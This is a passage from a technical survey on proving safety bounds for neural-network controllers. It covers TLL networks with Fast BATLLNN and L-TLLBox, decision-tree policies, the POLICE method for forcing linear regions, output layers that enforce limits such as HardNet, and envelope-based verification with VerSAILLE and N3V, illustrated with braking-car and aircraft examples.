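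Fast BATLLNN avoids this by finding where each function crosses the limit. The states with $\ell_i(x) = a$ form a hyperplane, such as a line when there are two inputs. The $N$ hyperplanes cut the input space into regions. Within a region, the same functions are below $a$ everywhere, so one check per region is enough. If every group contains a function below $a$, the whole region violates the limit.

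Suppose the car's command must not fall below −5, to protect the passengers. Only $\ell_2$ crosses this limit, at 9 m, so there are two regions. Below 9 m, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are both under −5, so each group contains a function under −5 and the controller breaks the rule. Beyond 9 m, only $\ell_1$ is under −5, so the second group has no such function and the controller follows the rule.

(The pseudocode that Ferlez and colleagues print for this step tests a different condition from the one they derive. The program itself seems to be correct, since its answers in a later competition agreed with those of other tools.)

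The tool starts in one region and crosses its borders into the neighbouring regions, then into their neighbours, and so on. It groups regions by the number of hyperplanes crossed to reach them, so many processor cores can share the work and the program has to store only one group at a time. It stops at the first region that violates the limit.

### How many regions there are

Let $r(N, n)$ be the largest number of regions that $N$ hyperplanes can create with $n$ inputs. When one adds the last hyperplane, the other $N - 1$ cut it into at most $r(N-1, n-1)$ pieces, and each piece splits one existing region in two. Hence

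$$r(N, n) = r(N-1, n) + r(N-1, n-1).$$

Binomial coefficients follow the same rule, $\binom{N}{k} = \binom{N-1}{k} + \binom{N-1}{k-1}$. Since there is one region when $N = 0$ or $n = 0$, this gives

$$r(N, n) = \sum_{k=0}^{n} \binom{N}{k}.$$

| Linear functions | 2 inputs | 5 inputs | 12 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 211 | 21,700 | 910,596 |
| 64 | 2,081 | 8,303,633 | about $4.2 \times 10^{12}$ |

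For a fixed number of inputs $n$, the number of regions grows roughly as $N^n/n!$, where $N$ is the number of linear functions. This growth is polynomial in the size of the network. Going from 20 to 40 functions multiplies the number of regions by about 4 with two inputs, but by about 10,000 with 12. The number never exceeds $2^N$, so a network with 16 linear functions has at most 65,536 regions however many inputs it has. The lower check becomes infeasible only when there are many inputs and many linear functions.

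An earlier algorithm, in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (2020), cuts the input space wherever two of the linear functions are equal. With 20 functions and two inputs, cutting for all 190 pairs can produce 18,146 regions instead of 211. That algorithm can handle limits on combinations of commands, but the exponent in its running time is about twice as large.

Some exponential growth is unavoidable if the number of inputs isn't fixed, because a lower check can encode 3-SAT. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, which counts as true if it is above 1/2. Each clause becomes a group containing the function $1 - x_i$ for each plain variable and $x_i$ for each negated one. A function is then below 1/2 exactly when its entry in the clause is true, so the network's output falls below 1/2 somewhere exactly when some assignment makes every clause true.

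The upper check avoids this problem because $M$ linear programs are enough, however many inputs the network has. This is consistent with the general hardness results, since rewriting an ordinary network as a TLL network may require exponentially many functions or groups. For a rule such as "the command must be at most −3", the form above lets the proof run with little computation. If only a lower limit matters, the designer can instead build the network as a minimum of maxima, which makes the lower limit quick to check.

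### Tests of Fast BATLLNN

Ferlez and colleagues compared their tool with three general verifiers (α,β-CROWN, nnenum and PeregriNN) on 240 TLL networks with two inputs, one output, and random linear functions and groups. There were 30 networks of each size, from $N = M = 8$ (256 neurons) to $N = M = 64$ (16,384 neurons). Each verifier had 300 seconds per problem.

With four processor cores, Fast BATLLNN settled all 240 problems in 17 seconds in total. nnenum settled 193, PeregriNN 186 and α,β-CROWN 153. On average, Fast BATLLNN was 960 times faster than nnenum with four cores and 435 times faster with 24.

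A second test kept $N = M = 64$ and raised the number of inputs from 1 to 30, with 20 random networks for each input count. Fast BATLLNN finished every problem within 300 seconds. With 30 inputs, 64 hyperplanes can create about $6.5 \times 10^{18}$ regions, so these problems must have been far easier than the worst case. Ferlez and colleagues suspect that their random networks stop getting harder to verify beyond a certain number of inputs.

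The choice of limits probably contributed too. The researchers sampled the network's outputs, doubled the width of the range they found, and drew the limit at random from this wider range. They also chose at random whether it was an upper or a lower limit. About three quarters of the problems generated this way have a violation, and the search can stop as soon as it finds one. The tool has to visit every region only when the limit is a lower limit and holds, which should happen in about one problem in eight. In a third test, with 15 inputs and up to 512 linear functions, some problems did time out, and the number of timeouts mostly rose as the networks grew.

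### Whether the benchmark favours the design

The comparison with general verifiers favors Fast BATLLNN. Most of those tools couldn't read the branching structure of a TLL network, so Ferlez and colleagues rewrote each one as a fully connected network with many zero weights, which they call "highly sub-optimal". The largest networks have 16,384 neurons, but their 64 linear functions of two inputs consist of only 192 numbers. An ordinary network trained for the same task might be much smaller. The speed-up therefore measures how much a verifier gains from using the TLL structure, not how much faster verification would be if a controller were a TLL network instead of an ordinary one.

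The hardware may also have affected the results, because the tests ran on CPUs and α,β-CROWN is designed for GPUs. Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022), in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, report a fairer test on 32 problems from the same set of networks, in which each team chose its own machine. Fast BATLLNN ran on a much weaker computer than the others and was still fastest or tied for fastest on all 32 problems, but α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB and VeriNet also solved all 32.

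| Tool | Problems settled | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Fast BATLLNN | 32 | 0.22 s |
| α,β-CROWN | 32 | 24.6 s |
| MN-BaB | 32 | 94.9 s |
| VeriNet | 32 | 595 s |

So for two inputs and up to 64 linear functions, the design saves time but isn't necessary for a proof. The saving could still matter when verifying trajectories, where a verifier may have to bound the same network thousands of times.

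### L-TLLBox

*Polynomial-Time Reachability for LTI Systems with Two-Level Lattice Neural Network Controllers* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2022) applies Fast BATLLNN to this problem. The physical system must be linear, meaning that its next state is $x_{t+1} = A x_t + B f(x_t)$ for fixed matrices $A$ and $B$. A car approaching a stationary obstacle is such a system if its acceleration stays constant between decisions.

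The tool L-TLLBox encloses the states that the system can reach after one step in a box that is at most $\varepsilon$ too large on each side. It starts with a box around the current states and finds the range of commands over that box by calling Fast BATLLNN repeatedly, halving the uncertainty each time. If the range is so narrow that the next state varies by less than the tolerance, L-TLLBox adds the resulting next states to its answer. Otherwise it halves the box along each of its $n$ axes and repeats the process on the $2^n$ smaller boxes.

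Narrow ranges can occur in large boxes, even where the network has many pieces, so the tool may stop splitting early. In the worst case it has to split until the boxes are so small that the steepest linear function can't change the command much. The running time then contains the factor

$$2^{Kn}, \qquad K = \left\lceil \log_2 \frac{4\,r\,\lVert B \rVert\,L}{\varepsilon} \right\rceil,$$

where $r$ is half the width of the current set of states, $\lVert B \rVert$ measures how strongly commands affect the next state, and $L$ is the controller's Lipschitz constant. If $r$, $\lVert B \rVert$ and $L$ are all 1 and the tolerance is 0.25, then $K = 4$. The factor is 256 for two state variables, about a million for five and $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ for 12. Each box also requires calls to Fast BATLLNN, whose own running time grows steeply with $n$. "Polynomial-time" in the paper's title therefore applies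 only to a fixed number of state variables.

$L$ is hard to compute for a general network, but for a TLL network the steepest slope among its linear functions is always a valid bound on $L$. The bound is exact if the network uses every function somewhere.

Ferlez and Shoukry also prove that one can compute the exact set of next states, rather than a box around it, in polynomial time for fixed $n$. But their bound on the running time contains $(mN)^{2^{n+1}}$ for $m$ commands. The exponent is 8 for two state variables and 64 for five, so this result is mainly of theoretical interest.

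L-TLLBox was tested on 40 of the random two-input networks, with $N = M$ between 8 and 32, each controlling a random linear system for three steps. L-TLLBox finished all 40. NNV, using its approximate method, finished 11 within the limit of four days per network. On those 11, L-TLLBox was between 32 and 5,392 times faster. NNV completed only one network with $N = 16$, which took it 139,000 seconds (almost 39 hours), compared with 25 seconds for L-TLLBox. L-TLLBox's final boxes had between 0.08 and 1.42 times the area of NNV's, so they were not always tighter. Because the experiment used random systems and only three steps, it gives little evidence of how tight the boxes would be over a long run of a real device.

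### Obtaining a TLL controller

Fast BATLLNN verifies a network already in TLL form. Ferlez and colleagues don't discuss converting an ordinary network to that form, or how much larger it might become.

Converting an ordinary network to a TLL network looks practical mainly for small controllers with few inputs. An ordinary network with five inputs and a single hidden layer of 20 neurons can have 21,700 pieces, each with its own linear function. A TLL network with that many functions could have about $4 \times 10^{19}$ regions in a lower check. With two inputs, the same hidden layer gives at most 211 pieces, and the lower check has at most 22,367 regions, few enough to check easily.

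The alternative is to design the controller as a TLL network from the start. Ferlez and colleagues cite earlier work that does this for linear and nonlinear systems, and a method for repairing unsafe TLL controllers. Ordinary gradient training may be difficult, though. At any state the command equals one of the linear functions, so a training step based on that state changes only that function. A function that is never selected during training never improves. The groups are also a problem for gradient steps because a function either belongs to a group or doesn't. The designer therefore has to choose the groups beforehand or search for them another way.

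Some controllers may need few linear functions. The grid-cell networks of Tian and colleagues reached their target rewards on CartPole with 16 linear rules. A TLL network with 16 functions and CartPole's four inputs would have at most 2,517 regions in a lower check. But the linear rules of a grid-cell network don't have to join up at the borders, so a continuous controller might need more than 16.

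### Work since 2023

Fast BATLLNN also entered the 2023 competition but could compete only on the TLL benchmark (*The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, 2023). It isn't among the 13 tools listed in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), although the benchmark is still in use. The benchmark's networks still have two inputs and random linear functions, so results on it can't show how the design would perform for a trained controller with five or 12 inputs.

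## Decision trees, forced linear regions and output layers that enforce the bound

A decision tree also gives each part of the state space its own simple rule, but it finds the rule through a series of comparisons. Each comparison tests one input against a threshold, and the result determines which comparison comes next. The series ends at a leaf, which holds the command. *Safety verification of decision-tree policies in continuous time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) gives a small tree for CartPole. If the pole's angle is at most −0.014, the tree pushes the cart left. Otherwise, it pushes left if the pole's angular velocity is at most −0.201 and right if not.

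Because each comparison involves only one input, the states that lead to a given leaf form a box. The leaf's command is either a constant or a linear function of the state. If it is linear, the signs of its coefficients give its exact range on the box, as they do for a grid-cell network. To prove a bound over a region, it is therefore enough to check each leaf that overlaps the region. A tree with 1,000 leaves needs at most 1,000 checks, however many inputs it has. Unlike the cells of a uniform grid, its boxes can also vary in size.

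### Extracting a tree from a trained network

Trees are hard to train by gradient steps, because a small change in a threshold leaves the command at most states exactly as it was. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, train a network first and then fit a tree to it. Their method, VIPER, works as follows:

1. Run the network on the task, and record every state together with the network's command.
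2. Fit a tree to these records with a standard algorithm.
3. Run the tree on the task, and record the states it reaches together with the command the network would have given there.
4. Add these to the earlier records, fit a new tree, and repeat from step 3. At the end, keep the tree that performs best.

Step 3 is necessary because the tree's mistakes take the system into states that the network never reaches, so the first set of records doesn't cover them. An earlier method, DAGGER, already did this. VIPER also gives more weight to states where a mistake is costly. The weight is

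$$V(s) - \min_a Q(s, a),$$

where $V(s)$ is the future reward the network expects to earn from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the future reward if the first action is $a$ instead. In CartPole, the weight is large when the pole is about to fall and small when it is upright and still.

The weights make the trees much smaller. On a version of Pong with seven numerical inputs, VIPER's tree needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, compared with 7,967 for DAGGER's. But *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

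With continuous actions, finding the minimum in the formula is itself an optimisation problem. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists VIPER among the methods that work only with discrete actions. But Bastani and colleagues did extract a tree for half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with continuous commands. They don't explain how they weighted the states. The tree earned a reward of 4,014, about 4% less than the network's 4,189.

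That tree has 9,757 nodes, including 4,879 leaves. If each leaf holds a constant, checking a fixed limit on one command takes 4,879 comparisons, which a computer finishes almost instantly. By comparison, a grid with only two intervals for each of half-cheetah's usual 17 inputs would have 131,072 cells. A tree of this size can be verified even though a person could not follow it.

### Why the proof covers only the tree

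The tree imitates the network on recorded states and may differ from it elsewhere. A tree extracted from the braking controller with the hidden spike commands −4 m/s² everywhere if no recorded distance lies between 10.05 and 10.15 m. Proving that this tree obeys the limit of −3 m/s² is trivial, but the network still speeds up at 10.1 m.

Violations don't necessarily carry over from the tree to the network either. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree from a network that plays a simplified Pong, in which the ball bounces off a wall instead of an opponent. The network and the tree both had perfect scores in 50 test games. A solver then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree's paddle oscillates and can miss the ball. The network did not fail from that position, but the researchers note that it might fail from others. After they added one comparison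 to the tree, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

Bounding the difference between the network and the tree on every leaf might transfer the tree's proof to the network, but this requires verifying the network, which the tree was meant to avoid.

A better approach is to run the tree on the device and use the network only as a teacher, so that the proof applies to the program that issues the commands. This loses some performance, as in half-cheetah, and makes the command jump at the borders between leaves. Linear leaves can reduce both problems. For CartPole with continuous forces, Bastani and colleagues obtained a perfect reward from a tree with one comparison and two linear leaves, though its teacher was a classical control algorithm rather than a network.

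A ReLU network can also be converted into a tree that computes exactly the same commands, so a proof about one also holds for the other. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) does this and reports verification up to 21 times faster on one control task and up to twice as fast on CartPole. However, the comparisons in such a tree must test weighted sums of the inputs, because a neuron's boundary is usually slanted relative to the input axes. The leaves are therefore not boxes, and there can be as many of them as the network has linear pieces.

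### Trees trained directly

Extracting a decision tree from a network requires a good network to begin with. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2024) lists this as a drawback, along with the lack of any guarantee on the final tree's size or quality. Its method searches for a tree directly and needs only a simulator of the system, not its equations. A search over trees is easiest when each leaf has only a few possible commands, so one would first reduce a continuous action range to a few values.

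Gradient training can produce a tree with continuous commands if the comparisons are temporarily softened. Where the hard tree tests whether $x_i$ exceeds a threshold $t$, the soft tree computes a number between 0 and 1 that rises steeply near $t$, and uses it to mix the commands of the two branches. The mixture changes smoothly with $t$, so gradient steps can improve the thresholds and the linear rules in the leaves together. Researchers have trained such trees for simulated driving. The proof has to be about the hard tree, because the soft tree mixes the leaves' rules rather than applying one at a time.

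### Tree policies in continuous time

Bounding a tree's command is easy, but proving that the system the tree controls stays safe is much harder. Schilling and colleagues prove that the general problem is undecidable even for systems with very simple dynamics, so no algorithm can settle every case. Over a limited time span the problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem and probably harder.

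The decision tree under study reads the state at fixed intervals, for instance every 0.02 s, and holds its command until the next reading while the physical system keeps moving. A common shortcut replaces the continuous motion with a formula for the state at each reading. This weakens the guarantee because the formula may be inexact, and because the system could enter and leave an unsafe state between two readings.

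A verifier can instead follow whole sets of states. At each reading, the tree's thresholds cut the current set into pieces, one for each leaf it overlaps. A single rule then applies to each piece, and the verifier computes where the piece can move before the next reading. With three leaves, one set can become up to $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ pieces after ten readings, though most sets overlap only some of the leaves. *VESPA* (2026) applies the same idea in discrete time to trees with one action per leaf. The cuts are exact for boxes, but a cut zonotope is generally not a zonotope, so VESPA has to enclose each piece in a slightly larger zonotope.

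### Forcing a network to be linear on a region

A designer who wants to keep an ordinary ReLU network can make it linear only where a proof is needed. *POLICE* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2022) does this by shifting the network's biases. The designer specifies a convex region by its corners, and the method ensures that each neuron is either on at all of them or off at all of them.

Checking the corners is sufficient because the input to a neuron in the first layer is linear in the state, and every state in the region is a weighted average of the corners. If the input is at least zero at every corner, it is therefore at least zero throughout the region, and the same holds for "at most zero". Either way the neuron stays linear on the region, so the inputs to the second layer are linear too, and the argument repeats for each layer. (Balestriero and LeCun also call the condition necessary, which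 isn't quite right. The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$ everywhere, although both neurons switch at zero.)

For example, the braking region covers distances $d$ from 0 to 20 m and speeds $v$ from 10 to 30 m/s, and a neuron could have the input $v - d - 5$.

| Corner ($d$, $v$) | Input before the shift | Input after adding 15 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 10) | 5 | 20 |
| (0, 30) | 25 | 40 |
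| (20, 10) | −15 | 0 |
| (20, 30) | 5 | 20 |

The neuron is positive at three of the region's four corners, so the method makes it nonnegative throughout the region by adding 15 to the bias, the smallest shift that raises the last corner to zero. The neuron's bend then touches the region only at that corner.

The shift also changes the network outside the region, because each neuron has only one bias for all inputs. POLICE recomputes the shifts at every training step so that training can adapt the weights to them. In six tests, this made training steps 1.4 to 6.6 times slower. After training, the final shifts are added to the biases, so the network runs as fast as it would without them.

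Linearity makes a limit on the command easy to check. A linear function on a convex region has its maximum at a corner, so the command obeys a constant limit throughout the region if it obeys the limit at every corner. Linearity doesn't enforce the limit, however, so if the command breaks the limit at any corner, training has to continue, with no guarantee of success.

### The number of corners

A box over $n$ inputs has $2^n$ corners, one for each combination of lower and upper limits, so listing them becomes impractical when $n$ is large. Balestriero and LeCun point out that other shapes have fewer corners, and they use simplices in their timing tests. A simplex, the generalisation of a triangle, has only $n + 1$ corners. For 12 inputs, that is 13 corners instead of 4,096.

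A simplex that covers a box also covers a lot of space outside it, though. The unit square fits in the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), which has twice its area. With 12 inputs, the same construction gives a simplex with about 18,600 times the volume of the box, and the network would have to be linear on all of it.

For a box, one can compute the shift without listing all the corners. Once a layer is linear on the box, the input to each neuron in the next layer has the form $a^\top x + b$ there, and the signs of the coefficients show which corners give its minimum and maximum. These two values are enough to compute the shift if one chooses the neuron's sign from its value at the centre instead of by majority vote, which Balestriero and LeCun say is an arbitrary choice. Tracking the coefficients takes about as much computation as evaluating the network $n + 1$ times.

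### POLICEd RL

Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, in *POLICEd RL*, use a forced linear region to keep a robot out of unsafe states. Suppose a quantity $y$, a weighted sum of the state variables, must stay below a limit. They define a buffer, a strip of states just below the limit, and force the controller to be linear in it. They also estimate a number $\varepsilon$ such that, in the buffer, the rate of change of $y$ differs from some linear function of state and command by at most $\varepsilon$. It is then enough to check that

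$$\dot{y} \le -2\varepsilon$$

at every corner of the buffer. At the corners, the linear function is at most $-2\varepsilon + \varepsilon = -\varepsilon$. Since the controller is linear too, this holds throughout the buffer. The true rate is therefore at most $-\varepsilon + \varepsilon = 0$, so $y$ can't rise through the buffer and reach the limit. The check needs only a simulator, which computes $\dot y$ at each corner, and not the equations of motion. But it does need the corners themselves, and the researchers acknowledge that $2^n$ of them become prohibitive in high dimensions.

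They tested the method on a simulated robot arm with seven joints, which had to reach a target without entering a forbidden region. In 500 runs the arm never entered the region, and it reached the target in 93.4% of them. With the same training algorithm but no forced linear region, the arm stayed out of the forbidden region in only 28.4% of runs.

The guarantee depends on an estimate of $\varepsilon$ from sampled data, and Bouvier and colleagues point out that the proof fails if this estimate is too low. The method also requires the command to affect the rate of change of $y$ directly. This is true of a joint's position if the command is a velocity, but not if it is an acceleration. The braking car doesn't meet this requirement either, because the brakes change its speed at once but its distance only later.

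Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024), in *Learning to Provably Satisfy High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems*, extend the method to such cases with a buffer that limits speed as well as position. The permitted speed towards the limit is proportional to the remaining distance, so it falls to zero at the limit. In some states no action can prevent a violation, such as when a car is one metre from a wall at high speed, so the guarantee covers only trajectories that enter the buffer slowly enough.

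The original POLICE handles one region, and *mPOLICE* (2025) extends it to several. Inside each region, the controller is still limited to a single linear rule, which may be too simple if the region is large.

### Clipping and rescaling

The third approach is to add a last layer that makes a violation impossible. Suppose the network outputs a number $z$, and the allowed commands in state $x$ run from $l(x)$ to $h(x)$. The simplest layer clips $z$ to this interval:

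$$a = \min\big(h(x),\, \max(l(x),\, z)\big).$$

When the obstacle is near and the car is fast, the allowed interval is −8 to −3 m/s². If the network outputs −1, the command becomes −3, and if it outputs −5, the command stays at −5. The limit holds whatever the network's size, weights and number of inputs, so proving it doesn't require verifying the network.

Clipping can slow down training. If the upper limit is −3 and the network outputs −1, the command is clipped to −3, and a slightly different output would give the same command. The gradient is therefore zero, and that state contributes nothing to the training step. If the right command there is −6, training may never reach it. A small penalty on the amount clipped restores a gradient that pushes the output back towards the allowed interval.

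Rescaling avoids the abrupt loss of gradient. It extends the tanh layer for constant limits to limits that vary:

$$a = \frac{l(x) + h(x)}{2} + \frac{h(x) - l(x)}{2}\tanh z.$$

Every $z$ now gives a command inside the interval, and changing $z$ always changes the command, though only slightly when $z$ is far from zero. At $z = 3$, the gradient is about 1% of its value at $z = 0$, so training is slow when the best command is close to a limit. Unlike clipping, rescaling also changes commands that were already allowed. With $z = 1$, the car accelerates at 0.81 m/s² when the range is −8 to 2, and brakes at 3.60 m/s² when it is −8 to −3. The network has to learn to compensate for this.

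### Projection for several commands

If a limit ties several commands together, the layer can move a forbidden combination to the nearest allowed one. For one limit $c^\top y \le b$ on a list of commands $y$, the formula is

$$y - \frac{c}{\lVert c \rVert^2}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c^\top y - b).$$

Suppose acceleration plus twice the steering angle must be at most 3, and the network outputs an acceleration of 2 and a steering angle of 1. The sum is 4, which is 1 too high. Since $\lVert c \rVert^2 = 1^2 + 2^2 = 5$, the layer subtracts 1/5 from the acceleration and 2/5 from the steering angle. This gives 1.8 and 0.6, so the sum is exactly 3.

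With more than one limit, finding the nearest allowed point generally requires an optimisation program at every decision. Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, replace it with a single formula. If the limits are $b^l(x) \le A(x)\,y \le b^u(x)$, with one row of $A$ per limited combination, the layer computes

$$y + A^{+}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(b^l - Ay) - \mathrm{ReLU}(Ay - b^u)\big], \qquad A^{+} = A^\top (AA^\top)^{-1}.$$

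This moves every violated combination to its limit and leaves the others unchanged. The result is always allowed, though it isn't always the nearest allowed point. With one command and $A = 1$, the formula reduces to clipping.

Min and Azizan also prove that the layer doesn't restrict what a network can learn. With clipping, an output outside the interval moves to the nearest edge, which brings it closer to any ideal command inside the interval. So if an unrestricted network can approximate an allowed controller, it does so at least as well with the layer added.

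The formula requires the rows of $A$ to be linearly independent, so the number of limited combinations cannot exceed the number of commands. This is a serious restriction for controllers. A car with two commands, acceleration and steering angle, already needs two rows for the ranges of its actuators, so it cannot have a third row for a safety limit on their combination. *HardNet* suggests a general optimisation solver for such cases, but this is slower and makes the proof depend on the solver as well.

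### The effect on performance

Min and Azizan tested their layer on a simulated vehicle that must avoid two elliptical obstacles. The limits on its commands come from control barrier functions, a standard way to turn a requirement to stay out of an area into a limit on the command in each state. The cost function measures the vehicle's distance from its target over time and its control effort.

| Controller | Cost | Largest violation | Training time |
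|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 422 | 157.6 | 256 min |
| Network with a penalty for violations | 480 | 6.9 | 255 min |
| Network with the HardNet layer | 519 | 0 | 370 min |
| Simple controller, corrected by optimisation | 948 | 0 | none |

The layer eliminated violations but raised the cost by 23% compared with the plain network. Part of this increase is unavoidable, since driving around an obstacle takes longer than driving through it. The controller took about 12 times as long to evaluate as the plain network, but was over 200 times faster than solving an optimisation problem at each decision.

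The last row shows the drawback of adding a safety correction afterwards. The simple controller was designed without regard to the obstacles, and the correction makes the smallest possible change to each command, regardless of the later effects. A network trained with the layer in place can learn a route around the obstacles. The comparison favours HardNet somewhat, because the simple controller had no training. Comparing HardNet with a plain network trained first and corrected afterwards would have shown more clearly how much training through the layer helps.

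### What still needs a proof

An enforcing layer removes the network from the proof, but it relies on the limits being usable in every state. The allowed interval must never be empty. Suppose a car can brake at up to 8 m/s² and has to stop before an obstacle $d$ metres away. At speed $v$ it needs a deceleration of at least $v^2/(2d)$, so the interval is

$$-8 \;\le\; a \;\le\; -\frac{v^2}{2d}.$$

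At 20 m and 20 m/s, the upper end of the interval is −10, so no command satisfies both limits. The clipping formula above outputs −10, which the brakes can't deliver. The interval is non-empty only if $v^2 \le 16d$, which at 20 m means a speed of at most 17.9 m/s. One therefore has to prove that the car never leaves the set of states where this inequality holds. The proof uses the limits and the car's motion, but not the network's weights.

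With several commands, the rows of $A(x)$ must also remain independent in every state. If a row shrinks to zero, the formula divides by zero. A row close to zero also causes problems, because the command then has little effect on the limited quantity and the layer must change the command a lot to correct a small violation. If the row is 0.001 and the excess is 0.1, the command changes by 100, which is probably far outside the actuator's range.

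The program must also compute the layer correctly. Taking a minimum or maximum involves no rounding, but the version with ReLUs can make rounding errors that break the bound. If the upper limit is −3 and the network outputs 100 million, the layer should subtract 100,000,003, but single-precision arithmetic, which many networks use, rounds this number to 100,000,000. The command is then 0, which is above the limit. A network should never output such a large number, but the guarantee is supposed to hold for every network.

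Finally, the limit must be sufficient to prevent a crash. If the layer enforced only the braking rule's limit of −3 m/s², the car could satisfy it at every decision and still crash.

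## From bounded actions to a system that stays safe over time

Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s is 40 m from a stationary obstacle and can brake at up to 5 m/s². Full braking stops it in exactly 40 m. If it coasts for half a second first, it has 30 m left and hits the obstacle at 10 m/s even under full braking. Coasting is dangerous here only because it leaves the car in a state from which it can no longer stop in time.

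Proving that a system stays safe over time requires a model of how the controller's actions change the state. An engineer can use this model to derive, in advance, a bound on the action in each state (a controller envelope), to track all possible states step by step (reachability analysis), or to show that some function of the state always changes in a safe direction (a Lyapunov or barrier function).

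### Deriving an envelope for braking

Let $v$ be the car's speed, $D$ the distance to the obstacle, $B$ the strongest available braking and $T$ the longest time between two decisions. If the controller chooses the acceleration $a$ and holds it for a time $T$, the car covers $vT + \tfrac12 aT^2$ and ends at speed $v + aT$. Full braking from that speed takes another $(v + aT)^2/(2B)$. The car can still stop in time if

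$$vT + \tfrac12 aT^2 + \frac{(v + aT)^2}{2B} \;\le\; D.$$

For $v = 20$, $D = 50$, $B = 5$ and $T = 0.5$, coasting needs $10 + 0 + 40 = 50$ m, so the envelope just allows $a = 0$. Accelerating at 1 m/s² needs $10 + 0.125 + 42.025 = 52.15$ m, so the envelope forbids it. Solving the inequality for $a$ gives an explicit upper limit on the command:

$$a \;\le\; \frac{1}{T}\left(\sqrt{\frac{B^2T^2}{4} + B(2D - vT)} - \frac{BT}{2} - v\right).$$

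| Distance at 20 m/s | Highest allowed acceleration |
|---|---|
| 60 m | 4.5 m/s² |
| 50 m | 0 m/s² |
| 45 m | −2.4 m/s² |
| 40 m | −5 m/s² |

(The formula assumes that the car is still moving at the end of the period. If it stops earlier, it needs $v^2/(2|a|)$ instead.)

After obeying the limit once, the controller must also be able to obey it at the next decision. After one period, the new speed $v'$ and distance $D'$ satisfy $v'^2 \le 2BD'$, since the car can still stop. Full braking is then allowed, because with $a = -B$ the left side of the envelope's inequality simplifies to $v'^2/(2B)$, which is at most $D'$. So a controller that has obeyed the envelope so far always has at least one allowed command, and the same argument applies after every later period. Because every allowed decision preserves the condition $v^2 \le 2BD$, it is called an invariant.

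The controller may also decide earlier than $T$. As long as the car is moving forwards, the left side of the inequality never shrinks as $T$ grows, so a command that is safe for half a second is safe for any shorter time.

For this car, the envelope forbids only commands that make a crash unavoidable. Envelopes for more complicated systems can be stricter than necessary, so a network that breaks one may still be safe.

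### VerSAILLE

The upper limit on $a$ does not mention the network, so one can prove the envelope safe first and then check any network against it. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* turns this idea into a general method called VerSAILLE, which has three steps:

1. Write the envelope as a program that lists every command the controller may choose in each state. Prove that no sequence of these choices leads to a crash, using differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that interact with continuous motion. A proof assistant called KeYmaera X checks the proof.
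2. Use an existing method, ModelPlex, to derive a formula from this program that tests whether the envelope allows a given command in a given state.
3. Search for a state that satisfies the invariant but in which the network's command fails the test.

If a sound verifier finds that no such state exists, the system with the network as its controller is safe for unlimited time. The proof is the same induction as for the braking car. In any state that satisfies the invariant, the network chooses a command that the envelope allows, so the next state satisfies the invariant too. The third step, which concerns single decisions, is the only one that involves the network, so an engineer who retrains the network has to repeat only that step.

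In the paper's main example, a car follows another car that drives at constant speed. The envelope contains the familiar cruise-control limit, $2B(p + Tv + \tfrac12T^2a) > (v + Ta)^2$, where $p$ is the gap and $v$ the relative speed, which is negative when the gap is closing. A second condition covers the case where the gap stops closing and starts to widen within one period. The gap is then smallest in the middle of the period, where it equals $p - v^2/(2a)$, and this must be positive. (Anyone who reuses the formulas should check the signs, because full braking appears as $-B$ in the envelope and as $B$ in the test derived from it.)

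Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, but the conditions here contain squares and products, joined by "and" and "or". The paper's tool, N3V, encloses each nonlinear condition between piecewise linear ones. It also groups the conditions so that the verifier analyses each part of the input region only once. For one aircraft network, this leaves about 19,000 verification problems instead of the 39 trillion that a simple expansion of the formula could produce.

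A violation that the verifier reports may be due only to the approximation. N3V therefore uses a solver to check the exact conditions on the whole region around the violation where the network is linear. Because the network is a single linear formula there, the solver's problem has only as many unknowns as the network has inputs, regardless of the number of neurons. This exact check makes the method complete for ReLU networks as well as sound.

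### Case studies with cars, aircraft and a Zeppelin

For cruise control, the researchers trained one network with two layers of 64 neurons and one with four. N3V took between 47 and 300 seconds, depending on the network and the approximation. It found that the larger network chose unsafe commands for about 3% of its inputs, and a simulated run from one of these unsafe regions ended in a crash. The researchers then retrained the network, starting about 13% of the training runs in the unsafe regions. After two such rounds, N3V took 124 seconds to prove the network safe except at gaps below 0.08 with a relative speed between −2 and 0.1, where an emergency brake would be needed.

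The guarantee has no time limit, but it covers only runs in which the gap stays at or below 100 and the relative speed stays between −200 and 200. The limit on braking is 100, which is about ten times the acceleration of gravity if the units are metres and seconds. The example therefore demonstrates the method but does not prove anything about a realistic car.

The paper also tested four reachability tools on the larger network, using 0.009% of the states that N3V had covered. NNV took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds of driving, and CORA, JuliaReach and Polar did not prove even that. The comparison somewhat favors N3V, because it starts from an envelope that already contains the proof about the physics, while the other tools have to analyze the physics themselves.

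An earlier team had proved an envelope for vertical collision avoidance in aircraft, where a system advises the pilot to climb or descend. N3V checked eight networks of 270 neurons each, one for each piece of advice the system could have given previously, against intruders in level flight. It proved two safe, in 0.35 and 0.28 hours. The other six were unsafe, and mapping all their violations took 3.7 to 5.5 hours per network. In one case, the network reverses earlier advice to climb and tells the pilot to descend, leading to a near collision six seconds later. The proofs do not cover the advice "clear of conflict". When the intruder was climbing or descending, N3V found violations even in the two networks it had earlier proved safe.

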